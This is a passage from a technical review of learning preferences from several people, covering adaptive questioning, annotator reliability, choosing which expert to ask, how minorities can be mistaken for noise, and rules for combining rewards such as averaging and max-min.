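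A language model can also supply a prior over continuous weights. In *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026), the model estimates trade-offs, such as how much a new user would pay to save time, and the system converts them into a distribution over weights. Across seven choice datasets, this improved accuracy before the user answered any questions by 5 to 40 percentage points over an uninformed prior. It was about as useful as survey data from 6 to 40 people, so it mainly helps a new system's first users.

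### Asking about preferences directly

A chatbot can ask people what they want instead of having them compare responses. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPE, a system that asks how much a user wants a given quality, such as a conversational tone or formal definitions. "Cold start" means the system has no earlier data about the user.

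CAPE first learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together. For each task it considers 15 criteria, of which a typical user cares about two to four, and it asks five questions. In one example, two users rate a conversational tone 5 and 1 out of 5. CAPE then asks the user who answered 5 about humour and the user who answered 1 about formal definitions. After the questions, it predicts the user's whole profile, including criteria it didn't ask about, and passes the profile to a language model that writes the response.

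Bose and colleagues scored responses on a scale where 0% is a response written with no information about the user and 100% is one written with the user's true profile. Across medical, mathematical, social and commonsense questions, CAPE averaged 80.8%, while a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5%. Writing for the average user, without asking anything, averaged 75.5% (72.4% to 82.1% depending on the subject), so CAPE's five questions added only about five points.

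The reinforcement-learning system needed between 2.5 and more than 15 times as many questions as CAPE to reach the same score. CAPE's advantage came mostly from information about which preferences go together. Without it, a user's answers barely improved on the average profile. Five adaptive questions worked as well as six random ones when CAPE had this information.

A third measure was how often different answers from two users led to different next questions. This happened 39% to 62% of the time with CAPE and 0% to 28% with reinforcement learning. Changing the questions is not useful in itself, since CollabLLM, a language model trained for general conversation, changed them more often than CAPE on the mathematical problems but scored only 26.4% there.

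A language model played all the users, which matters more for direct questions than for comparisons because each simulated user could look up the answer in a written profile of its preferences. Real people often can't explain what they like, which is one reason to use comparisons. Another language model judged the responses against the same profile. An earlier study had checked the simulation and the judge against human judgements, but Bose and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover noisy, inconsistent or changing preferences.

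### Newcomers unlike anyone in the training data

Suppose the system has models of only the two L-M-R experts, and a newcomer wants the robot to keep to the middle and doesn't care about left or right. The question that best distinguishes the experts is L against R. The newcomer picks one at random, and the system then assigns at least 97% probability to one expert. If the newcomer picks R and then prefers M to R, the system still assigns 92% probability to the +2 expert. More questions could reveal that neither expert explains the answers, but a system limited to five questions may stop before then.

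Weighted sums of base rewards are more flexible than a list of types. If one base reward is for keeping to the middle, the system can represent a person who cares about nothing else, even if everyone in the training data also cared about other things. Kalra and colleagues tested P3L, their weighted-sum method, on simulated users whose behaviour did not appear in training. With 30 answers from each new user, it predicted preferences better than variational preference learning and led to better policies. But as with hand-picked features, the system can't represent a concern that is missing from all the base rewards.

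People with uncommon preferences can get worse results even when the training data include others like them. *PAFO* (2026) reports that personalised reward models are less accurate for users with rare preferences, on a dataset where reward models supply the preferences. Common preferences appear more often in training, so they influence the model more. A list of personas can have a similar bias. Wang and colleagues warn that theirs may assign a low probability to people from under-represented groups, and that the language model may give those groups stereotyped answers.

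Among real people, Cai and colleagues found that accuracy for the worst-served 10% of new PRISM users was 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing, even though the training objective gave more weight to users who are hard to predict. The figure probably exaggerates the problem. With only about three test conversations per user, some users would score badly by chance and fall into the bottom 10%. Testing the same users on new comparisons would show how many of them the system consistently predicts poorly.

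## Choosing which expert to ask

A system that can identify its experts can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. Whom it should ask depends on why the experts disagree. If they want the same thing but differ in how carefully they choose, the system can favour those whose answers are most useful. But favouring some experts when they want different things can change whose preferences the system learns.

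### Reliability and goals

The usual measure of reliability is the rationality parameter β, which multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B; β) = σ( β × (R(A) − R(B)) )

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and β = 1 gives the standard formula. If A is worth 1 more than B, the person picks A 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5.

When the reward is linear, a person's answers depend only on the product β × ω. Their reliability, β, affects only the length of this weight vector, while a different goal changes its direction. A model with one shared ω and a separate β for each person can therefore represent only differences in length.

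*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that designers have to decide whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers. That decision should depend on why the answers are unexpected. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some answers reflect no underlying preference. A person who gives such answers would also have a β near 0. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) nevertheless assumes that each comparison has one true preference, even on controversial or subjective topics, and estimates how reliably each annotator identifies it.

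### When a less reliable expert is more useful

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies experts who share the same linear reward but have different, known values of β. The system first draws two items at random. For each expert, it considers both possible answers and calculates how far, on average, the resulting posterior would be from the true weights. It then asks the expert with the lowest expected error. With log loss, one of the paper's two error measures, this is the same as choosing the expert with the highest information gain.

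The most reliable expert is not always the best choice. Suppose the system knows that the reward difference between A and B has one of two equally likely values:

| Possible values of R(A) − R(B) | Information from β = 1 | Information from β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 or +2 | 0.47 bits | 1.00 bits |
| +1 or +3 | 0.07 bits | 0.00002 bits |

In the first row, it is uncertain which item is better, and the reliable expert's answer settles it. In the second row, A is known to be better, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The reliable expert would pick A whatever the size, but the other expert would pick A 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. That expert's mistakes therefore provide evidence about the size of the difference.

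Barnett and colleagues tested the method on simulated restaurant recommendations, with 21 experts whose reliability, β, ranged from 0 to 4. The method learned the weights more accurately than always asking the most reliable expert, choosing an expert at random, or always asking one with β = 1. It first asked highly reliable experts, to learn which restaurants were better, and then less reliable ones, to learn how much better.

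This depends on knowing β. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the answers alone do not determine the scales of β and the rewards separately, so a high error rate could mean that the items are close in value or that the expert is careless.

### Paying for each question

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato et al., 2023) also considers the cost of asking an expert. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, and in the paper's hidden-utility bandit, it never observes those payoffs. At each step the agent can either choose an option, which produces an item and earns that item's hidden utility, or pay an expert to compare two items. When it asks, it pays the expert's fee and gives up the utility it could have earned in that step. The agent maximises total utility minus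 fees, giving less weight to later steps. It simulates several steps ahead, so it can recognise the value of a question that helps only in combination with later ones.

One example is a system that recommends conferences to a student and can ask professors which types of paper are more relevant. At the first conference, 80% of papers are applications and 20% are theory. At the second, 20% are applications and 80% are benchmarks. Benchmarks have a relevance of 5 and theory papers 1. If applications have a relevance of 8, the first conference is better, with an average of 6.6 against 5.6. If they have a relevance of 6, the second is better, with 5.2 against 5.0. Applications are more relevant than benchmarks in both cases, so the system has to learn how much more relevant they are.

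Freedman and colleagues compared two systems, one that chose which professor to ask and one that chose only when to ask and got a random professor. Over 20 such problems, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, the system that chose the professor earned more reward and learned the relevance scores more accurately. The system that got a random professor typically failed to identify the best conference.

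However, the three professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, so random assignment sent two-thirds of the questions to people who were almost guessing. At β = 0.01, it would take about 60,000 answers to tell a relevance of 8 from one of 6 with odds of 20 to 1. The benefit probably came from avoiding the two unreliable professors, not from learning from their mistakes. Always asking the third professor would also have avoided them, but the comparison did not include that rule.

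Fees mattered more in a simulated vaccine trial, where the "experts" were three tests for COVID-19: a symptom survey at $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a laboratory test at $62. The system identified the best vaccine with few tests. A policy that vaccinated people at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more during the trial but did not identify the best vaccine.

### Choosing the question and the expert together

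In both studies, the system chose the expert but drew the comparison at random. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) had already presented a method that chooses both the expert and the comparison under a fixed budget, to recover a single ranking. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) presents a method that chooses both to learn rewards for language models. It also gives each expert a separate β for each topic, since someone may judge legal answers well and mathematical ones badly.

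Their criterion, D-optimality, comes from the statistical design of experiments. Let d be the difference in features between two responses and p the predicted probability that the expert prefers the first. The Fisher information matrix measures how precisely the answers determine the weights:

M = Σ β² p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The sum runs over all the questions asked so far. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. If the questions have left some direction untested, the determinant is zero, so the criterion favours covering every direction. The system asks the question and expert that increase the determinant most, which means the pair with the highest value of

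β² p(1 − p) × dᵀ M⁻¹ d

The second factor depends only on the question and works like Shenfeld and colleagues' score for choosing questions. The first also depends on the expert. If the responses seem equally good, p is 0.5 for everyone, and the first factor is largest for the expert with the highest β. If one response seems better, the first factor is largest for an expert who would pick that response about 92% of the time, because a more reliable expert's answer would be too predictable and a less reliable expert's answer would be too noisy. This agrees with Barnett and colleagues' finding.

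In a simulation with 20 experts and a budget of 1,000 answers, the average error in the weights was 1.25 when the system chose both the question and the expert, 1.48 when it chose only the question, 2.16 when it chose only the expert, and 3.30 when it chose neither. Choosing the question therefore helped more than choosing the expert.

Liu and colleagues also used the PRISM ratings, dividing the participants into 14 groups and treating each group as one expert. They estimated each group's β from the data, learned a reward from 5,000 selected comparisons, and used that reward to pick the best of several responses. People rated the chosen responses 69.7 on average with joint selection and 68.7 with random selection. With larger batches of questions, the gap was only half a point.

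But PRISM's participants may disagree because they have different values, and this model can represent those differences only as differences in reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a later review by the same authors, describes individual variation in PRISM as a signal worth studying. It places models with a separate β for each person alongside models with personal rewards, and treats choosing questions and choosing annotators as a single design problem. Liu, Shi and Sun also argue that designers must first decide whether to estimate an average reward, a group's reward, a personal one or a robust compromise. This decision doesn't arise in the methods for choosing experts described so far, because they all assume one shared reward.

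### How a minority becomes noise

Suppose five people answer questions about L, M and R. Three have a weight of +2 and two have a weight of −2. All five are equally consistent, but the system assumes that they share one reward and estimates a β for each. It fits the answers best by adopting the majority's weight of +2:

| People | Choose R over L | β if it cannot be negative | β if it can be negative |
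|---|---|---|---|
| Three with weight +2 | 98% | 1 | 1 |
| Two with weight −2 | 2% | 0 | −1 |

If β cannot be negative, as in the models of Freedman and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, the best value for the minority is 0, the same as for someone who clicks at random. Their answers to any question then have no expected information, so the system stops asking them. The learned weight is +2, as if everyone strongly preferred R. Exclusion can also happen to people who care only about an unrelated feature, such as noise, because their β would also be about 0.

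Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of β could lead a system to ask some groups too rarely and miss important perspectives. Liu and colleagues found that their method remained stable when β was set too high, but they did not test values that were too low, which would make a group seem less reliable than it is.

In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), a robot learns one reward and a positive or negative trust value for each expert. If the value is negative, the robot reverses that expert's answers instead of discarding them. With three reliable simulated experts and one who always favoured the worse trajectory, the method recovered the right reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three who favoured the worse trajectory, it never did, because it trusts the majority and reverses the minority's answers even when the majority is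 wrong.

In the five-person example, such a system would count each minority member's choice of L as evidence for R. A person with β = −1 and the shared reward gives the same answers as a person with β = 1 and the opposite reward, so no number of comparisons can distinguish a saboteur from someone who sincerely wants the opposite. The designer has to decide which interpretation to use.

### Experts with different rewards

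Myers and colleagues avoid this problem by learning several rewards, but their model assumes anonymous answers drawn at random from the experts, so the system cannot choose whom to ask. If the system knows who is answering, it can choose both the person and the question. Suppose it knows the two L-M-R rewards and their shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and wants to find out which reward each person has. Asking a newcomer to compare L and R provides 0.84 bits of information about which reward that person has. Asking the same question of someone who has already picked R over L once provides only 0.06 bits.

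The best person to ask also depends on what the system needs to learn. To refine a mode's weights, it should ask people who clearly belong to that mode. To personalise its behaviour for someone, it should ask that person. To estimate the shares, it should ask new people chosen at random.

These aims can conflict. Suppose 60% of people have a weight of +2 and 40% have −2, but the system sends two-thirds of its questions to the second group because its estimates of their weights are less certain. If it then treats the answers as anonymous, it will estimate the shares as one-third and two-thirds. The estimated average weight is then −0.67 instead of 0.4, and a robot that follows the average will choose L instead of R.

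Grouping the answers by person fixes this, provided each person keeps the same mode. The posterior becomes

posterior(ω, α) ∝ prior(ω, α) × Π_j [ Σ_m α_m × Π_{t ∈ T_j} P_m(x_t) ]

where T_j is the set of answers from person j. The share α_m now appears once per person rather than once per answer, so asking one person 20 questions doesn't make their mode look more common. The system can use earlier answers to decide whom to ask next without biasing the shares. But the people it can choose from must still represent the population, or it must reweight them. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes a strategy that selects annotators for this purpose, balancing their perspectives to reflect the population instead of looking only for the most informative person.

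### Both differences at once

A model could give each person a positive β to represent reliability and each mode a weight vector of length 1 to represent the goal. None of the methods found here combines such a model with a choice of whom to ask. Bıyık's mixture has several rewards but a single β for everyone. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses personal weights on shared base rewards, which can differ in both length and direction, but it fits them to existing comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues leave the active choice of experts to future work.

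Chhan and colleagues come closest to distinguishing careless users from users with a different goal. Their method calculates the covariance between each pair of users' answers and derives a weight for each user from the main pattern in these covariances. Careless users don't consistently agree with anyone, whereas members of a minority with its own goal agree with each other and consistently differ from the majority. But the method requires every user to answer every question, so it doesn't choose which expert to ask.

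Having several experts judge the same pair requires more answers, but it reveals whether they differ in reliability or in goals. A system that sends each question only to the most informative expert needs fewer answers but collects few of these shared judgments. One compromise would be to ask everyone a small set of common questions first, use the answers to separate reliability from goals, and only then choose an expert for each question.

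## Acting on several rewards

A system that has learned several rewards still has to decide what to do. Suppose it has learned the rewards of the two L-M-R experts exactly, and their shares are 0.6 and 0.4.

| Trajectory | +2 expert (60%) | −2 expert (40%) | Share-weighted average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | −2 | 2 | −0.4 | −2 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 2 | −2 | 0.4 | −2 |

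If the system can tell the experts apart, it can run a separate policy for each mode, choosing R for the first expert and L for the second. If it maximises the share-weighted average, as Dubey and colleagues do when choosing designs, it picks R for everyone. If it uses a max-min rule, which makes the worst-off person's reward as high as possible, it picks M. If M, like the hesitant left turn across traffic, were bad for both experts, the system would follow the max-min rule by choosing between L and R with a fair coin toss, which gives each expert an expected reward of 0.

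Separate policies give everyone a reward of 2, but only if the system knows which mode applies to each person. If it picks the wrong mode with probability e, the average reward is 2 − 4e, which is better than giving everyone R as long as e is below 0.4. Asking each person to compare L and R once reduces e to 0.018 and raises the average reward to 1.93. When a person's answers leave more doubt about their mode, the system can maximise an average reward weighted by the posterior probability of each mode for that person, instead of by each mode's share of the population.

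A system that describes users by a continuous vector z cannot train a separate policy for every value, so Poddar and colleagues train one policy that takes z as an input. During training, they draw values of z from the prior and score recorded behaviour with the reward for each value.

### What comparisons leave open

Averaging and max-min both weigh one person's reward against another's, and comparisons alone don't provide enough information to do this.

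Adding 5 to all of the −2 expert's rewards doesn't change that expert's choice probabilities. The average still favours R, because every trajectory's average rises by the same amount. But the −2 expert's rewards are now 7, 5 and 3, so the +2 expert has the lower reward for every trajectory, and the max-min rule switches from M to R. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum, plus or minus a constant, can rank the options the same way for every set of rewards that fits the preferences. This excludes max-min and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards together.

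One problem with a weighted sum is that it depends on the scale of each person's reward. Shirali and colleagues assume that the same curve links reward to choice for everyone. Without that assumption, the −2 expert's answers could equally come from someone with a weight of −4 and half the usual consistency, in which case L would be the best compromise. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia point out in *Policy Aggregation* (2024) that doubling one person's reward never changes that person's best policy but can change the best policy for the group.

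Separate policies avoid both problems when the system is sure of the mode. When it is unsure, a posterior-weighted average needs comparable scales too.

### Putting rewards on one scale

A simple solution is to give each person's worst policy a reward of 0 and their best policy a reward of 1. Both L-M-R experts then have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, whatever the size of their weights. But someone who barely cares about the outcome then counts as much as someone who cares a great deal. The scale also depends on which policies are included, since adding one terrible policy moves the other policies' rewards closer together, near 1.

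Alamdari and colleagues normalise rewards this way for convenience, but their voting and fairness rules use only each person's ranking of the policies. One of these rules lets any group with x% of the people veto x% of the options. With only L, M and R to choose from, the 40% can veto R and the 60% can veto L, which leaves M. Rankings avoid the problems of scale, but they don't show how strongly people feel. Arrow's theorem also proves that no voting procedure based on rankings can meet a short list of basic conditions for efficiency and fairness.

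Poddar and colleagues use win probabilities. They found that different values of z led to rewards of very different sizes, which makes it harder to train one policy for all users. They therefore replace the reward of a state s with the probability that the user would prefer it to a state s′ drawn from the data:

r′(s, z) = average over s′ of P(s preferred to s′ | z)

The result always lies between 0 and 1. If comparing an item with itself counts as half a win, the +2 expert's scores are 0.79 for R, 0.50 for M and 0.21 for L. R would score 0.83 for an expert with a weight of +4 and 0.55 for one with a weight of +0.2. So the method limits differences in scale but does not remove them, and it still cannot distinguish strong preferences from consistent choices.

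If a designer also used these scores to compare people, a very strong preference would count only slightly more than a fairly strong one. For example, with experts at +2 and −4, the average of the original rewards favours L, but the average of the rescaled rewards favours R, by 0.54 to 0.46.

Rescaling can change the best policy even for a single user, because rewards add up over time and win probabilities level off near 1. Suppose most states in the data have a reward of 0. A path through states with rewards of 8 and 0 has a higher total than a path through two states with rewards of 3 (8 versus 6), but after rescaling it scores lower (about 1.50 versus 1.91). The method therefore assumes that summed win probabilities are a good substitute for summed rewards, and that the states in the data are a sensible standard of comparison.

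In the simulated maze, policies trained on the rescaled rewards had the highest success rate of the four versions tested. Dividing each user's rewards by their mean worked very badly. On a task with a robot arm, dividing by the maximum reward worked about as well as using win probabilities. Each user had a personal policy in these tests, so the results show that rescaling can help with training, but not that it makes rewards comparable between people.

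Response times could provide some of the missing information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, b, for one option or the other. If v is the difference in utility, the person picks the better option with probability σ(2bv). Someone with v = 4 and b = 0.5 therefore chooses as consistently as someone with v = 2 and b = 1. But the second person takes four times as long on average, because they wait for more evidence and it builds up more slowly.

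Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together can recover the average preference of an anonymous population, even if each person answers only once. In tests on simulated data and on real choices between sooner and later rewards, their estimate did as well as one that used the true threshold. An estimate based on choices alone had an error that more data did not remove. However, the proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold and is therefore equally consistent. Response times would also be hard to interpret when people rank videos of a robot, because they spend much of that time watching.

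### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the max-min rule to language models. The system first sorts users into a fixed number of groups and learns a reward for each, using a version of expectation-maximisation. It then trains a single policy. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

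In the larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated users from two groups with different tastes and also judged the responses. The researchers repeated this with three pairs of groups. For one pair, the max-min policy beat the original model in 57.8% of comparisons for the first group and 55.6% for the second. A policy trained on a single reward, with ten times as many users from the first group as from the second, scored 56.0% and 45.0%.

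But the max-min system learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so it is fairer to compare it with a policy trained on a single reward that was also learned from equal numbers. That policy scored 55.9% and 52.6%. Max-min did better for all six groups, by 0.8 to 8 points, but the test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

The algorithm also compares the groups' rewards directly, so an arbitrary constant in a group's reward can determine which group it treats as worst off. A designer could instead measure each group's gain over some default behaviour. But in the L-M-R example, any change from the default makes one expert worse off, so the max-min rule would keep the default whichever trajectory it was.

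Another weakness is that when the worst-off group is small, the system has few answers from which to learn that group's reward, so it may protect the group's interests badly (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025, *SharedRep-RLHF*). In their replication of a film-review task from the original paper, the minority did roughly as well as the majority only once its share reached about 20%. Their alternative keeps the max-min rule but learns features from everyone's answers, so that only a few weights depend on each group's own data.

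They tested both methods with simulated groups. In one test, on mathematics problems, the majority wanted short answers, the minority wanted step-by-step explanations, and both wanted correct answers. The table shows the minority's average score. A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.415.

| Minority's share of the data | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | 0.239 | 0.137 | 0.194 | 0.317 | 0.296 |
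| Shared features | 0.310 | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.277 | 0.270 |

On one task, shared features helped when the minority was small, but separate models did better once the minority's share reached 15%. On film reviews, shared features did better at every share tested, up to 20%. In both tasks, the groups had something in common, which the method is designed to use.

### A few policies for many people

A system can train a few policies and assign each user to the most suitable one, as a middle ground between one policy for everyone and one for each person. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that this suits robots that need safety checks. In the United States, for example, medical exoskeletons that help people walk require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be hard to repeat for every user's personal policy.

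Their method, PREC, first trains a network on everyone's recorded trajectories, without any preference labels, to predict how each action changes the robot's state. This gives all users a shared set of features. PREC then uses expectation-maximisation to sort users into clusters and learn a reward for each. The deployer chooses the number of clusters. When PREC fits a cluster's reward, it gives members' labels full weight and everyone else's a weight of 0.05, which keeps a small cluster's reward from overfitting to a few people. Finally, PREC trains one policy per cluster.

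Users label single clips of behaviour "good" or "bad" instead of comparing clips. The probability of "good" is σ(R), so adding a constant to the reward changes the predicted labels. The labels therefore set each reward's zero point at the user's boundary between good and bad, which may be stricter for some users than for others.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 simulated users on four simulated walking and running tasks. The users differed in how they weighted three features, including stability and energy efficiency, and each labelled 50 or 100 randomly chosen clips. The researchers measured average utility, the average for the worst-off 30% of users, and the geometric mean, which penalises inequality.

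With accurate labels, PREC with three or five clusters beat the alternatives on all three measures in every task. These alternatives included a single pooled policy, a separate policy for each user, and a version of variational preference learning adapted to good/bad labels. The advantage largely remained when noise altered 16% or 28% of the labels. But some users still did badly. In the task with a four-legged robot, average utility was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worst-off 30% averaged only 0.17. (These figures are averages over versions with two, three and five clusters.)

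The best number of policies depends on how much data each person provides. In one task, personal policies improved steadily as the number of labels per user rose from 10 to 500, and at 500 labels they had the highest average utility and geometric mean. With few labels, the pooled policy was at or near the top for the worst-off users, so clustering does not always protect them best.

The study has not yet involved real people or physical robots. It also avoids the problem of comparing different people's welfare, because the researchers gave every user weights that add up to 1 and features between 0 and 1. With real users, they would have to justify a common scale before they could say who was worst off.

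### Personal or common?

The case for personal rewards is strongest when a decision affects only one person. Poddar and colleagues give the example of a robot putting away dishes. People organise their kitchens differently, and nobody gains if the robot follows the average arrangement. With personal policies, there is also no need to compare the scales of different users' rewards, provided the system can learn each user's preferences well enough.

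Shared safety standards or a lack of data about each user can justify a common policy, and a common policy is unavoidable when a single action affects several people. If two housemates disagree about where the banana belongs, the robot has to put it on one shelf. Using a policy fitted to whoever gave the instruction would favour that person without considering the other.

When a decision is repeated, a robot can alternate between the options different experts prefer. If the L-M-R experts shared a robot that chose R on six days out of ten and L on the other four, their average rewards would be 0.4 and −0.4, instead of 2 and −2 if it always chose R. This narrows the gap between them from 4 to 0.8, but lowers the share-weighted average from 0.4 to 0.08. Whether this is worthwhile is a value judgement. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates the statistical task of learning each party's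 reward from the normative choice of how to combine them, and notes that giving everyone equal weight is also a normative choice.

The robot's behavior may affect people other than those who answer the questions. A passenger in a hurry may want a car to drive aggressively, but this also endangers pedestrians and other drivers, who may never have answered a query. Learning the passengers' rewards and the share of each perfectly would not reveal what those people want. The designer would have to ask them too, or set limits on speed and distance that apply to every passenger's policy.
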